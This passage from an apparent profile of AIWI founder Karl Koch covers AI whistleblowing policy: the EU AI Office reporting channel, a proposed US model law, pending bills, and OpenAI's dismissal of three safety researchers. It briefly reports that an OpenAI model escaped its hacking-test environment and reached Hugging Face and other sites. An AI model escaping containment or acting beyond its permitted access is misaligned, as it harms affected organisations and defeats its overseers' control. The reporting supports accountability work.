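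Koch told Transformer, in *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, that an AI company had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign, although AIWI had offered to help the company before and after the launch. He would not name the company because he was still trying to work with it.

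## What has he argued to lawmakers and the public, and what is his role now?

A company can publish a good whistleblowing policy and then ignore it. Koch has therefore also asked lawmakers for an official outside the company who can understand a technical report, and for a legal right to keep one's job after making it.

### One expert office for Europe

The EU's AI Act puts the European AI Office, part of the European Commission, in charge of general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. But whistleblowers' reports normally go to authorities in each member state. Koch told The Cognitive Revolution in August 2025 that this arrangement had worked badly even for accounting fraud, which is much simpler. He was pushing for a single mailbox at the AI Office, run by people who knew the technology.

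He asked Labenz to imagine a researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area who finds something in a model that they can't explain and has to make an attorney general understand why it might be dangerous. Few officials could follow such a report, and reports like it will probably be rare. If 27 arrived in one year and each member state received one, no office would gain much experience. A single office would receive all 27 and might notice that three employees of the same company had described the same fault.

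The Commission announced a channel of this kind on 24 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission established Artificial Intelligence Act whistleblower tool*. Under the terms on the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page, people with a professional connection to a company under the Office's supervision can report violations anonymously, in any EU language, and attach documents. They can then answer questions through a secure inbox without giving their names.

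According to Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026), the Office also set itself deadlines to confirm receipt within seven working days, say within fourteen whether it can handle the case, and report on what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional cases. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) adds that three staff members receive all the reports and need the whistleblower's consent to pass on identifying details. AIWI called the rules promising but said it could not verify how they worked in practice.

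For the first eight months, secrecy was the main protection. Under EU law, the whistleblowing directive, which bans retaliation, covers violations of the AI Act from 2 August 2026. AIWI argued that the directive already applied, because it covers product safety and the AI Act is a product safety law. The Commission accepted that some reports about product safety, consumer protection or privacy were already protected, but said that reports about the AI Act were not automatically protected.

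Koch and Santeri Koivula, an EU fellow at the Future of Life Institute, explain the directive in an online guide. In their example, an employee reports that their company has poor cybersecurity around one of its most powerful models, a breach of the AI Act. If the company then demotes the employee, it has to prove that the demotion was unrelated to the report.

The guide also lists some limits. Member states may be slow to implement the new protection. It is unclear whether the directive covers risks that come only from internal deployment, the area that interested Koch most in his conversation with Labenz. The directive also protects only people whose work relationship falls under EU law, so an engineer with a Californian contract can use the Brussels channel but gets no EU protection against dismissal.

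That gap is serious because OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI are all based in the United States. According to Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*, Koch pointed out that American regulators also accept tips from abroad, although they can do little to protect the people who send them. AIWI noted that a fifth of the SEC's whistleblower awards in 2021 went to people outside the United States. But the SEC pays for useful information, sometimes very well, and the AI Office does not, so an American insider would have to value the Office's expertise and confidentiality enough to take the risk without payment.

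When CEMS asked Koch which result made him proudest, he named this channel and said that AIWI had been "deeply involved" in getting the Office to launch it. But AIWI's own announcement describes "limited input" on the channel's policies, saying that AIWI gave expert advice while the Office was drafting them and planning how to present the channel.

Both descriptions could be right if Koch meant the campaign for a channel and AIWI meant the drafting. But the chairs of the group that wrote the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI had also recommended a dedicated channel, and Blueprint for Free Speech says in *EU launches world's first whistleblower mailbox for AI* that it and other organisations had long asked for one. Koch clearly contributed, but there is no public evidence that the Office would have decided differently without AIWI.

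### A model law for the United States

Koch hoped that the European channel would set a precedent for the United States, where the bigger problem is the lack of legal protection. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, set out what a good American law would contain. Abra Ganz is head of AI policy at the policy organisation Pour Demain and has also advised on the EU channel. State or federal lawmakers could use their recommendations in a new AI bill or to amend an existing whistleblower law. The guide has seven headings:

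1. Scope of protected disclosures: the law should protect reports of lawbreaking and of dangers to public health, public safety or national security, whatever causes the danger. The person reporting needs a reasonable belief, not proof.
2. Protected individuals: contractors, former employees, job applicants, board members and outside evaluators should have protection as well as employees. So should people who help a whistleblower.
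3. Protected behaviour: companies should not be able to punish people for reporting, silence them with confidentiality agreements or force them into private arbitration. Fines should grow with a company's revenue, and managers who retaliate should face criminal penalties.
4. Disclosure channels: companies should run an anonymous internal channel that is independent of executives and the legal team. Insiders should also be able to go to regulators, law enforcement and members of Congress.
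5. Remedies: courts should be able to halt retaliation quickly, double the whistleblower's back pay and make the company pay the legal fees.
6. Employee notice requirements: companies should tell staff about their rights, through notices in the workplace or once a year in writing.
7. Agency requirements: authorities that receive reports need technical expertise, secure procedures and deadlines, and should publish figures on the cases they handle.

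Much of this comes from existing standards for whistleblower laws. The parts specific to AI deal with how AI companies employ people. For example, safety researchers report problems as part of their normal work, and in some states an employer can argue that a researcher who did so was just doing the job and was not a whistleblower. Ganz and Koch want the law to protect this "duty speech" explicitly.

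Another difficulty is that courts might not count equity when compensating whistleblowers for lost pay. According to self-reported figures that Ganz and Koch cite, the median engineer at Anthropic earns about $557,000 a year, and 44 to 57 percent of it is equity (shares or something similar). If half is equity, an engineer who lost a year's pay after raising a concern would be left about $280,000 short by a court that counted only salary. Ganz and Koch think courts would probably count the equity too, but they want the law to make this explicit, because an engineer who is unsure may keep quiet. They also want temporary permission to stay for foreign employees, who may lose their visas along with their jobs and then have to fight the case from abroad.

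The rules of proof matter just as much, since companies rarely admit to retaliation. Suppose an engineer reports a skipped safety test on 1 March and the company dismisses her on 1 May. Under the guide's proposal, the law would presume retaliation because the dismissal came within 90 days of her report. If the company waited until July, she would first have to show that her report had probably contributed to the decision. The company would then need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway.

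These rules could also help someone who deserves to be dismissed. An employee with poor results might file a report just before a performance review and still be protected, because Ganz and Koch want protection to apply whatever the motive. The employee would still need to reasonably believe that the problem was real, which rules out invented reports but not trivial ones about genuine breaches.

Ganz and Koch do not ask American lawmakers to protect people who go to the press. They acknowledge that international standards protect this in grave or urgent cases, but say such protection has no precedent in the United States. Leaving it out probably makes their proposal easier to pass, but it also weakens Koch's arms-race argument, because a company would learn of a competitor's broken promise only if a regulator acted on the report or published it. Ganz and Koch stress that whistleblower protection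 needs an agency with the power to act.

They also cite evidence from other industries, where whistleblowers uncover 40 percent of fraud and internal audits only 16.5 percent. This suggests that insiders notice a lot that auditors miss. But fraud is already illegal, so the figures are weaker evidence of how well a law would encourage warnings about dangers that are not yet regulated.

### Dangers that break no law

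Koch, Ganz and Raqda Sayidali took up those warnings in an August 2026 article for Tech Policy Press. American whistleblower laws have usually followed disasters. Fraud at the energy company Enron led to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and the 2008 financial crisis led to the Dodd-Frank Act. The three want Congress to act before there is an AI disaster.

They consider the AI Whistleblower Protection Act the strongest proposal so far. Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025. It would protect people who report violations of federal law or a company's failure to respond to a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security.

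Their example is an incident from the summer of 2026, when an OpenAI model broke out of the environment in which the company was testing the model's hacking skills and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. If an employee had seen the danger beforehand and warned a government body, a law that covers only reports of lawbreaking would not have protected them if the company had not yet done anything illegal. Most state laws have this limit, though New York's does not. A federal law already protects reports of substantial and specific dangers, but only if they come from government employees.

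California's SB 53 does cover some dangers that break no law, but sets a much higher threshold. The danger must come from a catastrophic risk, which means that a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must also come about in one of several ways that the law lists, such as help with making a biological weapon. On a plain reading, the two standards would treat these warnings differently, assuming that the company has broken no law:

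| An employee warns that a model... | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|
| could help someone make a biological weapon | Protected | Protected |
| could escape a test and break into another company's systems | Only if the damage could be catastrophic | Probably protected |
| gives thousands of users dangerous medical advice | Probably not protected | Probably protected |
| is part of a race that is moving too fast | Not protected | Probably too vague |

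The second row matters most to Koch's argument. Under SB 53, legal protection for an employee who finds that a model can escape could depend on their guess at how much damage it would cause, and they may have no idea whether that would be a thousand dollars or a billion.

Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not required a catastrophe before someone may speak up about a substantial and specific danger. But in the case of Teresa Chambers, a chief of the US Park Police who had warned about understaffing, a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. Timing could be a problem for AI insiders, because some of their most serious concerns involve models that do not exist yet.

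In June 2026 Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress passes a defence bill every year, so the amendment gave the idea its best chance of a vote. Sayidali and colleagues say this version improved on Grassley's bill by adding contractors, but according to *Whistleblowing in Focus*, a summary by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, the original bill covered independent contractors too.

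The three authors praise both bills for protecting internal as well as external reports and for banning forced arbitration. But they find three significant gaps, which they think Congress could close with tools from other federal whistleblower laws. Overall, they object that the bills don't yet address every pressure that keeps AI insiders quiet. Ganz and Koch described several of these pressures in the July guide, including the fear of losing equity or a visa.

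The AI Whistleblower Protection Act was still a bill in mid-October 2026, when the National Whistleblower Center was campaigning for Congress to pass it. The amendment can take effect only if both chambers keep it in the final defence bill. Any measure that has not become law when the next Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### The OpenAI dismissals

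Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. At least two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had let two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records about it, and Korbak was their technical contact at the company.

OpenAI says it dismissed the three researchers for breaking clear rules on sensitive information. It told NPR (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026) that each had broken them more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It denies punishing anyone for raising concerns, and says it agrees with the researchers' safety recommendations and remains committed to working with outside evaluators.

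The researchers reject this explanation and say they do not believe that they went beyond their jobs in dealing with outsiders. Each describes a different conversation with the company:

- Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property and calls the stated reason a pretext.
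- Korbak says OpenAI told him that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing.
- Wang says the reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She had once needed access to the inbox for her work, she says, and could not get the IT department to remove it afterwards. By her account she opened the message by accident and reported it within minutes.

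OpenAI does not deny that contact with an evaluator played a part in the dismissals, and Wang does not deny opening the email. The two sides disagree about whether the researchers broke the rules and whether that was the real reason for the dismissals. Neither side has published the messages that could settle this, and METR declined to comment to NPR.

Koch wrote about the case in Fortune on 12 October with the AI researcher Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, a co-founder of the whistleblower support group Psst. In late September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had signed a White House accord in which AI companies promised, among other things, to work with independent evaluators. President Trump called the promises "morally binding". The dismissals came two days later. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Turner, Scorah and Koch, 2026) argues that under such a voluntary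 system a company shares what it likes and hides the rest.

In their summary, OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly dismissed people for allegedly doing so. That fits what Balesni and Korbak describe, but not Wang's case, which concerned an email inside the company. If OpenAI is right that Balesni and Korbak also mishandled information elsewhere, the summary doesn't fully fit their cases either.

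The article's better evidence is OpenAI's record of disclosing incidents, which doesn't depend on who is right about the dismissals. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack only after Hugging Face had announced it. The public then learned of more incidents involving a German-language wiki, an Australian government health site and US government websites. OpenAI kept at least one of them quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it. Sam Altman, the chief executive, conceded that the company had not been as fast as it would have liked.

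OpenAI's conduct also gives some support to the other side, because its voluntary disclosure produced real information. It chose to open its records to METR and Redwood Research, whose report showed how large the attack was, and it has been notifying organisations that its agents affected. But OpenAI selected the evaluators, decided how much they could see, and could end the arrangement at any time. Balesni fears that it will use the dismissals as a reason to end its arrangement with METR.

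The law Koch wants might not have protected the three. Korbak talked to METR as part of his job, so the rule on duty speech might have helped him. But METR is a private organisation, and the guide's list of external recipients includes only public authorities and members of Congress. Ganz and Koch also want to protect people who assist lawful investigations, but a court might not count an investigation that a company arranged for itself. If a court had decided that Korbak made a protected report, OpenAI would have had to produce its evidence.

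Fortune's subtitle describes the three writers as having "worked inside a frontier AI lab" and as helping AI whistleblowers. Koch does help whistleblowers, but the lab experience doesn't seem to be his, since none of his published biographies mentions a job at such a company. The subtitle doesn't specify which of the three it means.

### His role in late 2026

As founder and managing director, Koch leads AIWI's research, guidance, education and policy work, according to the biography in the July 2026 guide. Besides Third Opinion and the campaign for published policies, AIWI now offers a directory of lawyers and support groups, many of them free, and grants towards whistleblowers' legal defence.

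In June 2026 AIWI listed a team of ten: Koch, Nebl, Kosmas Zittel of the host association, a communications lead, a founder's associate who keeps in touch with insiders, a legal fellow, a research consultant, and three volunteers who helped with management, technology and design. Koch's most recent known publication is the Fortune article of October 2026.
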